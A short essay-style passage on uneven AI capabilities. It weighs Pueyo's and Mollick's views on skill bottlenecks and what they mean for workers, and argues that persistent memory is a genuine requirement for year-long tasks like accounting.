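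Winsome Marketing summarises a dispute about how long this unevenness will matter. The writer Tomas Pueyo argues that AI's abilities will expand until even its weakest ones exceed people's, at which point nobody will care about the unevenness. Mollick replies that bottlenecks matter in the meantime. If a job requires ten skills and a model has nine of them, someone still has to supply the tenth. When a developer removes such a bottleneck, the other nine skills become much more useful, so progress can seem slow and then abrupt.

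The two views are compatible if weak skills keep improving, since Pueyo describes the end of that process and Mollick describes the years before it. Morris and colleagues suggest that these stages could affect workers very differently. While models have very uneven abilities, they may mostly help workers, who can handle the tasks the models do badly. Models with more even abilities may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than workers, whom they could then replace quickly.

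The yardstick explanation works much better for reaction time than for long-term memory. An agent can work without a mouse, but it can't do a year of accounting without some way to keep what it learns about the firm. That method need not resemble human memory, and notes may be enough. But the job itself requires one, so the requirement would apply under any yardstick that included a year's work.
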